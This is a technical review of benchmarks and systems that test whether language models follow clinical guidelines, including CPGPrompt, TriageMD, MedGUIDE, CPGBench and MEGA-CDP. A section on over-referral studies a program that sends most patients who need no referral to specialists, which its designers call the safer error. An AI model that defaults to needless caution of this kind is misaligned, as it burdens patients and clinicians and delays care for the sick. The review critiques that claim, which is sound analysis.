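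Part of that weakness may come from how the benchmark encodes the rules. In one case that Huang and colleagues publish as a violation, the model answered that patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment, that the trial setting had caused no departures from the plan, and that the analysis was appropriate. It rated the domain low risk, but the benchmark's rules give "some concerns" for those answers. Cochrane's 2019 flowchart appears to give low risk. The encoding is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because in this domain applying the benchmark's rules to the model's answers matched the experts' ratings more often than the model's direct ratings did (68% against 56%).

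In another published case, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "no information", which the tool allows, when asked for evidence that missing data had not biased the result. It then followed the branch for "no" and answered the next question, which applied only after a "no" or "probably no".

The rates may also make Gemini 3.1 Pro look better than it is, because they leave out responses that the scoring program could not read. Only 554 of its 626 assessments counted, compared with all 626 for GPT 5.1. Ratings that follow the rules can also be wrong. When ordinary code applied the flowcharts to Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, every domain rating followed the benchmark's rules by construction, but only 71% matched the experts' ratings.

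## Stepwise routing tested on other guidelines

In stepwise routing, a program chooses the branches, whereas in the RoB 2 test the models chose them. Apart from the Pittsburgh study, the most detailed test of this design is CPGPrompt, which Deng and colleagues built for three guidelines published in 2015, on headache, low back pain and suspected prostate cancer.

### CPGPrompt's engine and its patients

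The program sends GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, one yes/no question at a time, such as "Does the patient have a thunderclap headache?" A yes triggers the action attached to the node, such as referral to an emergency department, and a no leads to the next node. At nodes with several criteria, the program counts how many are met. It also logs every question, answer and branch, including the yes or no that BDT's pseudocode doesn't store.

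The trees put the most urgent conditions first, so each tree is close to a long chain with an exit at every node. A patient with no warning signs reaches the end only after a "no" at every node.

Another language model wrote 323 vignettes from the trees. Some describe one finding from the guideline, some describe several, some pair a finding with another that the patient denies, and some describe nothing that calls for action. Three clinicians reviewed ten vignettes per guideline and suggested only minor wording changes. As in the COVID-19 test, an error in the trees themselves would not show up in the scores.

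Some of the vignettes are also easier than a real note. The prompt for single-finding headache cases included an instruction for the writing model to state the diagnosis outright. In the published example, a 36-year-old woman with a thunderclap headache is already in an emergency department and has had a brain scan and a lumbar puncture. GPT-4o can answer the question about her by finding the words "thunderclap headache" in the last sentence.

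### "Refer or not" and the exact action

Deng and colleagues ran each vignette five times. They scored whether the program referred the right patients and whether it chose the exact action the guideline prescribes. The table also includes the F-score of a hypothetical system that refers everyone, calculated from the number of patients who needed referral.

| | Headache | Low back pain | Prostate cancer |
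|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | 128 | 99 | 96 |
| Patients who needed referral | 98 | 99 | 91 |
| Refer or not: precision | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refer or not: recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refer or not: F-score | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-score if everyone is referred | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Possible actions | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| Exact action: precision | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Exact action: recall | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
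| Exact action: F-score | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The program missed none of the 288 patients who needed referral, which Deng and colleagues call a critical safety feature, but a system that refers everyone would also miss none. Referring everyone would also match the program's F-score on back pain, where every patient needed referral, and come close on the other two guidelines. The prostate cancer set had only five patients who didn't need referral. The program got all five right, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 45% on such patients.

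Only the headache set has enough of these patients to test whether the program can hold back. With all 98 necessary referrals made, the number of needless ones, $x$, follows from the precision:

$$\frac{98}{98 + x} = 0.82, \qquad x \approx 21.5.$$

So the program referred 21 or 22 of the 30 headache patients who needed no referral.

The label "referral" also covers more than sending a patient to a specialist. According to Deng and colleagues, the actions for back pain range from simple painkillers and monitoring to specialist assessment, yet all 99 patients count as referrals. Perfect recall for back pain therefore means only that the program recommended some action for every patient.

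The study's abstract gives 0.85 as the lowest F-score for the referral decision. That can't be right, since any system with perfect recall scores at least 0.87 on these headache patients. The precision and recall in the results table give an F-score of 0.90. The abstract also gives 0.47 instead of 0.44 for the exact action on headache, but this difference is too small to matter here.

The exact action is a better test because a system can't get it right by always giving the same answer. The headache result is poor. The average precision of 0.66 and average recall of 0.53 would combine to an F-score of 0.59, but the average of the separate F-scores for each action is only 0.44. A gap like that arises when the balance between precision and recall differs between actions, so the program must be recommending some actions too often and others too rarely.

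The scores for the exact action also depend on the type of vignette:

| Content of the vignette | Headache | Low back pain | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finding | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Several findings | 0.41 | 0.73 | – |
| One finding present, another ruled out | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| No finding that calls for action | 0.06 | – | 1.00 |

The score is only 0.51 even for headache patients with a single finding, who should have been the easiest. The 0.06 in the last row looks worse than it is, because 8 or 9 of those 30 patients correctly got no referral. If the others were assigned six different wrong actions, each of those actions would add an F-score of zero to the average, bringing it down to about 0.06.

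Deng and colleagues also varied the length of the back pain vignettes. The F-score was 0.84 for short vignettes, 0.76 for medium and 0.82 for long. The long vignettes did nearly as well as the short ones, though Deng and colleagues conclude that longer notes add noise. Vignettes of unrestricted length, which averaged 239 words in both cases, scored 0.77 in this comparison and 0.72 in the main results, so differences of this size may well be due to chance.

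The study didn't test GPT-4o with the whole tree in a single prompt or without the tree, so its scores don't show how much the stepwise design helped.

### Where the paths went wrong

The most persistent problem with the headache guideline was negation, in phrases such as "denies neurological deficits". One published vignette describes a 55-year-old woman at a routine check-up who has no complaints, denies any weakness or new headaches, and has a normal examination. She should not be referred, but the program often referred patients like her. A doctor would have had no reason to open the headache guideline for her.

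GPT-4o need not misread many negations to produce this result. Suppose the headache chain contains 20 questions and the model wrongly answers yes to 6% of them. The share of patients without warning signs who reach the end is then

$$0.94^{20} \approx 0.29,$$

or about 9 in 30, which is what the reported precision implies. A patient with a real warning sign is in the opposite position, because a missed sign can still lead to a referral if the model wrongly says yes to a later question. The shape of the tree therefore pushes recall up and precision down.

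A more detailed question might reduce these errors. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (2026) also uses one yes/no question per warning sign. It compares the question alone with a prompt that defines the sign, lists its key symptoms and states when to count it as present.

GPT-4o had difficulty with the back pain branches that depend on timing. The tree has one branch for a first episode that began within the past 12 weeks and another for pain that also began within 12 weeks but has not improved after one to six weeks. One vignette describes a 45-year-old man whose first episode of back pain has lasted ten weeks. Its label lists only the first-episode branch, but he may also fit the other, since the note doesn't mention whether the pain has eased. The weakness in both his legs takes priority over either branch, but for a patient without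 it, a careful doctor could choose either. Some of these errors may therefore come from the tree or the vignette and not from GPT-4o.

The prostate cancer guideline relies mostly on PSA, a blood test, and the model had less trouble with numbers. One vignette describes a 65-year-old man with a PSA of 22 micrograms per litre, above the guideline's limit of 20 for any age. Deng and colleagues found that borderline values were harder for the model, because it has to combine them with the patient's age. For instance, a PSA of 5 can be high for a man of 50 and normal for one of 75.

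The program also tended to stop before the end of the correct path. For example, the correct path for a patient with migraine might contain ten questions. If GPT-4o wrongly answers yes to the third, which concerns an emergency, the path ends seven questions early with the wrong referral.

The early stops have a simpler explanation than the cautious strategy Deng and colleagues infer. In a chain with an exit at every node, a wrong yes always shortens the path and a wrong no always lengthens it, so short paths show only that wrong yes answers had the larger effect. The published example question also doesn't mention that a yes leads to a referral, so a model given only the question could not be answering yes in order to trigger one.

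### Is over-referral the safer error?

Deng and colleagues argue that a missed referral is usually worse than a needless one, because a patient whom the system wrongly sends home may get no treatment, while a clinician can correct a needless referral. They also say that needless referrals can put pressure on emergency services, raise spending, lengthen waits and lead to unnecessary tests.

The burden of unnecessary referrals depends on how many patients need referral. In the headache test 77% did, so precision was high even though the program also referred most of the others. Suppose only 5 of 100 headache patients in a family doctor's practice need referral. At the same error rate, the program would refer all 5 and about 68 of the other 95. Only 7% of its referrals would be necessary, and specialists would have to find the 5 urgent patients in a queue of 73. The longer queue would delay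 care for the people who are really ill, so a program that refers nearly three-quarters of the patients who don't need it does little for safety.

The argument also treats all referrals alike, so a patient counts as correctly referred even if the guideline calls for an emergency department and the program recommends a routine appointment. The trees start with the most urgent conditions, so a path that stops early usually leads to an action that is too urgent, which is the less dangerous error. But Deng and colleagues don't report how often the program chose an action that was not urgent enough, which would matter more to a doctor than the recall.

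### Reading a patient's replies

*Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a chatbot built for patients who give facts one at a time and in their own words, rather than all at once as in a vignette. Its 100 flowcharts come from a family medical guide by the American Medical Association and contain 930 yes/no questions in total.

The program asks the question at the current node, and GPT-4o-mini labels whether the patient's reply is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds unsure. The program moves on only after a definite yes or no. Otherwise it repeats the question or asks the patient to confirm. BDT and CPGPrompt lack this way of handling uncertainty.

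To test it, four language models played the patient, and each wrote 40 replies to every question, or 37,200 in total. Liu and colleagues report that the program handled 99.10% of replies acceptably. They count every decision as acceptable except a definite misreading, or a failure to recognise a reply as off topic. These are the results for replies that lean towards yes or no, in per cent:

| Kind of reply | Read correctly, program moves on | Program asks again | Misread, program moves on |
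|---|---|---|---|
| Brief ("Nope.") | 96.88 | 1.23 | 1.89 |
| Detailed | 96.85 | 2.79 | 0.35 |
| Hedged ("I doubt it, but I guess it's possible") | 23.49 | 76.19 | 0.31 |

Asking again is sensible when a patient hedges, but the score counts it as fully correct even when the reply was clear. A program that marked every reply as unsure would score 100% on brief, detailed and hedged replies, yet never reach a recommendation. CPGPrompt's referral score has the same weakness, because always choosing the cautious option gives perfect recall.

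The score also covers single replies, not whole conversations. If a patient gives brief replies to eight questions and errors are independent, the chance of no misreading is $0.9811^8$, or 86%. With detailed replies, the chance is 97%.

Liu and colleagues publish examples of the misreadings, and many of them come from how the flowchart words the question:

- "Do you get little or no exercise on most days?" A patient replied, "No, I don't get much exercise." This means yes, but GPT-4o-mini recorded a no.
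- Another question asked about vomiting or diarrhoea. The patient had diarrhoea but no vomiting, and the model again recorded a no, as if both were necessary.

Mistakes with "or" made up 59% of the misreadings of detailed replies. Asking about each criterion separately, as CPGPrompt does, would probably prevent most of these mistakes but make the conversation longer. Rewording the exercise question as "Do you exercise on most days?" would take seconds.

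A chatbot also has to choose the right flowchart before it can follow one, a step that the COVID-19 and CPGPrompt tests skip. TriageMD chose the right flowchart 84.66% of the time from the patient's age, sex and opening sentence. For an eight-month-old girl who kept rubbing her left ear, it chose the flowchart on crying in infants instead of the one on earache. A search that returned three candidates included the right flowchart in 95.29% of cases, and Liu and colleagues suggest showing all three to the patient. If the program chooses alone and the patient gives eight brief replies, the chance that it picks the right flowchart and reads every reply correctly is $0.8466 \times 0.86$, or about 73%. The share of patients who get good advice could be higher, because a wrong flowchart may still lead to the right advice.

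### Choosing the next question

In TriageMD the flowchart determines the next question, while other interview systems leave more of that choice to the model. *Using Medical Algorithms for Task-Oriented Dialogue in LLM-Based Medical Interviews* (Reis, Henriques and colleagues, 2025) extracted questions from 1,020 diagnostic algorithms in the journal *American Family Physician* and grouped them to find a general set of opening questions. After each reply, the model either closes the topic or writes its own follow-up questions. The interview ends when it has covered enough topics, such as medicines, allergies and family history.

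This system uses questions from published algorithms but does not follow their branches. Five doctors tried it and rated its usability at 86 out of 100 for the patient version and 88.5 for the doctor version. No patients took part, and Reis and colleagues did not measure whether the interviews collected the right facts, so the ratings don't show whether a model can follow a guideline.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested RoB 2, measured this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* They took paths from diagnostic decision trees and hid the last three or four facts on each. The model could ask for one fact per turn, which another language model supplied, and had to decide when to stop asking.

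Without the trees, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reached the right outcome in 55.7% of cases with three missing facts and 54.6% with four. With all 59 trees in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 88.4% and 85.0%. Huang, Zhang and colleagues consider this close to a best-case result because the test cases used the trees' exact wording.

The remaining errors came mostly from incomplete questioning. With the trees available and four facts missing, GPT-5-mini collected all four in the prescribed order in 111 of 227 conversations and was right in all of them. In 94 others, it kept to the order but left out at least one fact, and it was right in 68% of those. The order of the questions also mattered, most visibly when the model had no trees. With three facts missing, it was right in 82% of conversations in which it asked for all three in the right order, and in 62% of those in which it asked for all three in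 the wrong order.

These figures support stepwise routing, since a program that follows the tree asks every necessary question in order. They are not proof, because the conversations in which the model asked all the necessary questions may have been about easier cases.

Chen and colleagues found a much larger loss when models had to collect the facts themselves. Each model had the full guideline text, asked a simulated patient one question per turn and decided when to stop. Average accuracy over the 16 models was 40.51 percentage points lower than when they received the complete case. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best in conversation, fell from 75.38% to 45.40%. In one published conversation, it reached the right decision despite skipping steps, adding unnecessary ones and reversing the order of others.

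Part of the average drop comes from formatting failures. GPT-5.4 completed only 75% of its conversations in the required format, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99%, so its 30-point drop must come from the questions it asked or how it used the answers.

Neither study had a program choose the questions for the same patients, so neither directly shows how much of the loss stepwise routing prevents. In the closest experiment, Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave models logic puzzles with three missing facts and rejected any answer given before the third question. With this rule, Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, gathered enough information in 53.2% of attempts, up from 27.5%. For the stronger GPT-5-mini, the share rose only from 85.8% to 88.7%, which could be due to chance. Similarly, in the Pittsburgh results, BDT improved on the if-else prompt by much more for GPT-3.5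 Turbo than for GPT-4.

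## Large benchmarks that supply or presuppose the guideline

CPGPrompt covered three guidelines and the Pittsburgh study only one, so neither can show how well models follow guidelines in general. Three larger benchmarks have between 7,458 and 32,155 test cases each. None uses a program to choose branches for the model, but they differ in how much of the guideline they give it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) supplied none of it. *MedGUIDE* also supplied none in its main test, but a second test put the relevant decision tree in the prompt. Chen and colleagues supplied the guideline's full text.

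| Test | What the model gets | What it must produce | Cases | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | A conversation | The next reply | 32,155 | 63.2% (GPT-5) |
| *MedGUIDE*, main test | A patient and a list of options | A choice | 7,747 | 64.4% (GPT-4.1) |
| *MedGUIDE*, second test | The same, plus the tree | A choice | 7,747 | 78.3% (o4-mini) |
| Chen and colleagues, complete case | The full guideline and a patient | Steps and a decision | 7,458 | 75.8% (Qwen3-235B-A22B) |
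| Chen and colleagues, conversation | The full guideline; the model asks for the facts | Questions and a decision | 7,458 | 45.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

The three sources used different patients, models and answer formats, so the table can't show whether a tree is easier to follow than a full guideline. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested Google's Gemini models on 3,200 patient scenarios built from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. The models consistently did better with condensed, structured excerpts in the prompt than with the full articles. But someone has to prepare those excerpts first, and any mistake in preparing them is an encoding error.

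### Replying without the guideline

Tan and colleagues built CPGBench from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025 in nine countries and regions or by two international organisations. An automated pipeline extracted 32,155 recommendations and generated one conversation for each, in which a simulated clinician applies the recommendation.

Each conversation is used in two tests. In the detection test, the model identifies the recommendation in the conversation and names the guideline it comes from. In the adherence test, the program cuts the conversation off just before the clinician first applies the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply. Another model then judges whether this reply agrees with the recommendation.

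The eight models identified between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations but named the right guideline for only 3.6% to 29.7%. Their adherence rates ranged from 21.8% for Llama3-8B to 63.2% for GPT-5. The conversation in the detection test already contains the advice, so a model can recognise advice it would not have produced itself. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far in interpreting the difference between detection and adherence as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. GPT-5 and Llama3-8B had almost the same detection rate (79.5% and 79.4%), yet GPT-5 adhered to nearly three times as many recommendations.

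The adherence test measures recall and use of guidelines more than execution. The model is given no rules to carry out and isn't told which of thousands of recommendations the judge will check for. If it follows a different guideline, or sensibly asks another question first, it may lose the point. It can also get the point without knowing the guideline. Tan and colleagues inspected 20 cases in which GPT-4o adhered to guidelines that appeared after its release. Some of these guidelines repeated advice from older editions, and some required little more than tact, such as encouraging a reluctant gambler to seek help. In another case, the guideline recommended tebentafusp, a specific immunotherapy for a cancer of the eye. GPT-4o mentioned only that newer therapies "like immunotherapy" might be an option, and the judge accepted it.

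Tan and colleagues had 56 clinicians check the material. The clinicians found that nearly all the shortened conversations gave an at least partly reasonable opening for the recommendation. However, they found that about 55% of the complete conversations had some part that was not fully reasonable, such as a failure to mention a treatment's risks or alternatives. The judge's assessments agreed substantially with theirs, although they could be lenient, as in the tebentafusp case.

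The results still matter for anyone who asks a chatbot for medical advice without supplying a guideline. GPT-5's adherence was 61.3% on 6,632 recommendations where an error could kill or seriously harm a patient within hours or days, slightly below its overall rate. This is a good reason for a hospital that plans to encode its guidelines to put them in the prompt, but it doesn't show how well a model would then follow them.

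### Cancer trees in the prompt

*MedGUIDE* tested many of its models on the same questions with and without the relevant decision tree, which allows a direct comparison. The questions come from 55 decision trees for 17 cancers, published by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. Each question describes a patient who has followed a path through a tree as far as the last step and asks what should come next. The answer options are all the leaves of that tree.

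The number of options varies, so the benchmark also reports a weighted accuracy. A question with $c$ options has a weight proportional to $1 - 1/c$, which is 0.5 for two options and 0.8 for five, so a right answer counts for more when guessing is less likely to produce it. The table gives weighted accuracy from 2025 for eight models, all of which are now old.

| Model | Without the tree | With the tree |
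|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Meditron-70B | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Medalpaca-7B | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Meditron-70B, a medical model, had the largest relative gain, rising from 0.230 to 0.462. Its plain accuracy without the tree was 25%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing on five-option questions, and even with the tree it got fewer than half the questions right. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is more encouraging, because this small model did slightly better with the tree than GPT-4.1 did without it.

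Even so, o4-mini answered 22% of the questions incorrectly when given the tree. That is a high error rate for a task in which the description is supposed to match every step of the path and the model only has to find the leaf. Faulty questions may account for some of these errors. DeepSeek-V3 gained almost nothing, for no obvious reason.

Some questions also give away the answer, a flaw that works in the opposite direction. One sample in the paper describes a man with leukaemia for whom "the plan is to initiate arsenic trioxide for a total of six cycles". It then asks for the next step in his consolidation therapy, and the right answer is arsenic trioxide consolidation. The models that wrote the questions had been instructed not to do this.

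Another sample asks whether to consider whole lung irradiation for a boy with bone cancer, and the right answer is to consider it. GPT-4.1 nevertheless chose continued chemotherapy when it had no tree, arguing that irradiation was too toxic. It chose correctly when given the tree, after tracing the boy's path through it. A question that hints at its answer therefore doesn't guarantee a correct response, but if such questions are common, the scores in both columns of the table are too high.

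The quality filter was unlikely to catch descriptions that revealed the answer, because none of its ten criteria, which included medical plausibility and grammar, covered this. Descriptions scored higher on one criterion if they included every step of the path, so the filter may even have favoured those that included one step too many. It cut 16,000 questions to 7,747. Six annotators, whom the paper calls medical experts, rated 500 questions on the clinical criteria, and a model trained on their ratings scored the rest. The annotators were aged 24 to 28. One was a third-year medical student, and the others came from fields such as biology, epidemiology and statistical genetics.

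*MedGUIDE* also tested whether training a model on the text of the trees could replace including them in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.471 to 0.477 after training, compared with 0.654 when the prompt included the tree. Meditron-7B's score doubled to 0.304, which was still poor. Shen and colleagues later trained their model on worked questions generated from the rules, which is closer to practising the task.

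In real use, a program must also pick the right tree. A small classifier did this correctly for 98% of the cancer cases, compared with 85% for TriageMD's choice of flowchart. The classifier's task was far easier, because a description that already names the cancer is easier to match to a tree than a patient's opening complaint.

### Scoring a path through the full guideline

Chen and colleagues gave the models a harder task by using full guidelines, in which the rules are written in prose and mixed with background and tables. The test set of their benchmark, MEGA-CDP, has 230 English and 210 Chinese guidelines. Half of the reference paths have six or more questions, and the longest has 31. The model must list its steps, one criterion per step, and then either state a single conclusion from the guideline or reply that the guideline doesn't apply.

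Two accounts of the same path rarely use the same words or the same number of steps, so a program can't compare them line by line. The Pathway Consistency Cost, the distance measure mentioned earlier, handles this in three stages. For the 71-year-old ankle patient with no past ulcer and an eGFR of 55, the reference path covers ulcer history, kidney function and age, in that order. The model might write only two steps, "Kidney function is adequate" and "The patient is over 65".

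First, a judge model (GPT-5.4 Mini) compares every reference step with every model step and scores each pair from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (the same decision). Chen and colleagues average five rounds of scoring. Second, the program converts the scores into distances, so that 5 becomes 0 and 1 becomes 1:

| Reference step | "Kidney function is adequate" | "The patient is over 65" |
|---|---|---|
| Past ulcer? | 1.00 | 1.00 |
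| eGFR below 30? | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Aged 65 or over? | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The 0.25 corresponds to a score of 4, because the model covered the kidneys but left out the limit.

Third, the program looks for the cheapest way to match the two lists from beginning to end. It starts at the top left of the table and finishes at the bottom right. With each move it goes one step forward in one list or both, and never back. One step can therefore pair with several steps in the other list. The cost is the average distance over the $K$ pairs along this route:

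$$\text{PCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{i_k,j_k} = \frac{1.00 + 0.25 + 0.00}{3} \approx 0.42.$$

The ulcer question has no true match, so it is paired with the kidney step with the full penalty. The result multiplied by 100 is 42, close to the average for Qwen3-235B-A22B.

The measure can penalize a sensible change of order more than a dangerous omission. Suppose the model words all three questions perfectly but asks about the kidneys before the ulcer. The shortest route then has a total distance of 2 over three or four pairs, which gives a score of 67 or 50 (higher is worse), depending on how the program breaks the tie. If the model instead leaves out the ulcer question and words the other two perfectly, the score is only 33. Yet in the ankle tree, leaving out the ulcer question can change the drug, while swapping the two questions can't, because a yes to either leads to paracetamol.

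### Close paths and right answers

Chen and colleagues also report the share of reference steps that a model covers in the right order, which is easier to interpret than the cost. All figures below are for the complete case, except in the last column.

| Model | Path cost | Steps covered in order | Right decision | Right decision in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4 | 74.1% | 63.1% | 23.7% |
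| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4 | 67.9% | 75.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 41.2 | 60.0% | 75.8% | 26.6% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 42.4 | 58.2% | 66.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 34.3 | 68.0% | 63.0% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 50.2 | 47.5% | 63.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, instruct | 37.3 | 65.3% | 63.9% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, thinking | 51.3 | 46.0% | 66.2% | 26.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on both path cost and accuracy, unlike GPT-5.4. Baichuan-M3-235B, a version of Qwen3-235B-A22B with further medical training, lost nine points of accuracy on complete cases but did better when it had to ask for the facts.

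The two Qwen pairs are the most puzzling. A "thinking" variant works through a problem at length before it answers, while an "instruct" variant answers directly. The thinking variants covered about 20 percentage points fewer of the steps but were as accurate or slightly more accurate. They may check some criteria in their preliminary reasoning and leave them out of the final list, which is all the judge reads. If so, the gap in coverage measures how fully the models report their steps.

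The conversations partly test this explanation, because their paths consist of the questions the model actually asked. The thinking variants were again further from the reference, at 73 against 62 for the smaller pair and 69 against 58 for the larger. But they completed far fewer conversations in the required format (76% and 80%, against 97% and 99%), which may explain much of the difference.

Chen and colleagues name four kinds of path error. Applied to the ankle patient, whose correct path is ulcer, kidneys, age, they look like this:

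| Error | Path |
|---|---|
| Omission | Kidneys, age (the ulcer question is missing) |
| Redundancy | Ulcer, blood pressure, kidneys, age |
| Skipping | Ulcer, then straight to age |
| Reversal | Kidneys, ulcer, age |

Omission and skipping overlap because a model that jumps ahead also leaves something out. The published conversation in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision by following a faulty path contains all four errors.

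Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30-point drop in conversation probably overstates the difficulty of asking questions. The simulated patient could answer only "Yes" or "No", and had to invent a plausible answer when the case description didn't cover the question. An invented "Yes" might lead the model to a conclusion that fits the patient's answers but differs from the reference answer. This can happen only if the model asks a question that isn't on the reference path.

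The test also used models from one family in several roles. GPT-5.2 extracted the trees and wrote the cases, GPT-5.4 Mini judged the steps, and GPT-5.4 had the best path score. GPT-5.4 also came first when Qwen3-8B judged the steps and when a text-similarity measure replaced the judge, so bias in the judge doesn't explain its lead. But GPT-5.4 may divide and word its steps much as GPT-5.2 does, which would help it under any judge. The size of the drop also depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4's 28.4 becomes 18.5 with Qwen3-8B and 62.9 with the text-similarity measure, so only results from the same judge can be compared.

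The best evidence for the measure comes from a comparison with human preferences. Two annotators saw a reference path and two model paths, and chose the model path closer to the reference. The measure matched their choice in 90% of 200 pairs, as often as the annotators agreed with each other, so it does measure closeness to the reference. But the annotators also took the reference as given, so their choices can't show whether its order was the only sound one. All 200 pairs came from conversations, so the path scores for complete cases have had no similar check.

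### When the guideline contradicts the model's memory

A model given a guideline in its prompt may have learned a different version in training. Paxlovid is a natural example, because much of the training text presumably still gives the old limit on kidney function.

A direct test would deliberately change a rule. Suppose the prompt contains the COVID-19 tree with the minimum eGFR for Paxlovid raised from 30 to 45, and the patient has an eGFR of 38. A model that follows the text will rule Paxlovid out, while one that relies on memory will recommend the reduced dose. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on clinical guidelines. The closest experiments used real guideline revisions, altered trial reports or altered patient descriptions.

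In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 real changes between successive versions of guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new version and asked for current advice. Another model judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that had changed.

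| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Outdated knowledge from training explains little of the shortfall. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. More often it dropped a qualification, got the strength of the recommendation wrong or applied it to the wrong group of patients. When Zeng and colleagues told it to prioritize the new evidence, outdated content fell to 4.3%, but the share of complete answers barely changed (59.3%). The old advice was also in the prompt, so some of the outdated content may have come from there rather than from training.

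Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those were clinically incorrect. Outdated content was most common, at around 10%, after changes in the strength of a recommendation or in who qualifies for a treatment. The new Paxlovid rule is a change in who qualifies.

Other experiments suggest that models rely too readily on the text they are given. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in reports of real clinical trials with made-up words, unrelated drugs, everyday objects or poisons. They then asked nine models whether the substituted treatment had raised or lowered an outcome. The models mostly answered as if the trial were genuine, even when it appeared to show that heroin was beneficial. Prompting the models to be sceptical increased the share of "uncertain" answers only slightly.

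This is less alarming than it sounds because the questions began with phrases such as "Given these studies", and a model can report a study's findings without endorsing them. But a doctor would surely have commented on the heroin, and the models seldom did. *HealthContradict* (2025) found similar deference on ordinary health questions. A correct passage raised the accuracy of the medical model Meditron3-8B from 82.4% to 91.1%, and an incorrect one lowered it to 60.8%.

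Outside medicine, however, *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models often favour what they learned in training over the text they are given, and that the effect of such a conflict depends on the task. Copying a fact from a passage requires no other knowledge, whereas choosing a treatment draws on both the supplied rule and what the model has learned about the drug.

Familiar rules can also mislead a model when the patient is unusual. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) changed facts about the patient so that a drug-safety rule gave a different answer. The average accuracy of 28 models fell from 63.6% to 45.1%. Medical models often recalled that a drug was risky but applied the threshold too broadly or missed an exception. A decision tree in the prompt would state the threshold, but the model would still have to apply it despite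 strongly associating the drug with risk.

Naming the right guideline version in the prompt does not work as well as supplying its text. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models asked to answer according to an earlier guideline, identified only by title and year, reached between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that web search raised adherence to recently updated guidance by 4.6 percentage points and to international guidance by 4.2, but results remained far below those with the right guideline in the prompt.

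If models usually follow the supplied text, they will probably also follow a mistyped threshold without warning, even when they learned the correct one in training. A hospital could ask the model to flag rules that look wrong, but the sceptical prompts had only a weak effect, which suggests that this safeguard would be unreliable.

Stepwise routing makes such conflicts less likely. In BDT, the model answers "Is the eGFR below 30?" without deciding what follows, so an outdated memory of the Paxlovid rule has little opportunity to affect the answer. In a single prompt, the same memory can affect both how the model reads the rule and which drug it chooses.

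## Experiments that change who applies the rules

An experiment can distinguish errors in reading a patient's record from errors in choosing a branch of the guideline by keeping the patient facts fixed and varying whether the model or a program applies the rules. Lu and colleagues did this in October 2026 with records of real lung cancer patients, using their system, MedDEx.

### Nine treatment scenarios for lung cancer

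The records come from LungCURE, a benchmark of 1,000 Chinese cases from 2019 to 2025. *Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined each patient's scan reports, pathology reports, gene tests and clinical notes into one document.

Doctors use three codes to stage a lung cancer, which means describing how far it has spread. T covers the tumour's size and what it has grown into, N covers the lymph nodes that contain cancer, and M covers spread to distant parts of the body. One of the patients had a 1.8 cm tumour, cancer in one nearby lymph node and no distant spread, so the stage was T1b N1 M0. Treatment also depends on driver mutations, which are changes in the tumour's genes whose effects targeted drugs can block.

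Lu and colleagues sort patients into nine treatment scenarios from American and Chinese guidelines. Their program checks these rules in order (M1 means distant spread):

```
if M1, driver mutation, progressed after treatment:  driver-positive, later treatment
else if M1, driver mutation:                         driver-positive, first treatment
else if M1, at most 5 metastases, first treatment:   limited spread
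else if M1, progressed after treatment:              driver-negative, later treatment
else if M1:                                          driver-negative, first treatment
else if tumour removed by curative surgery:          after surgery
else if N3:                                          locally advanced, inoperable
else if N2, T3 or T4:                                possibly operable
else:                                                operable
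```

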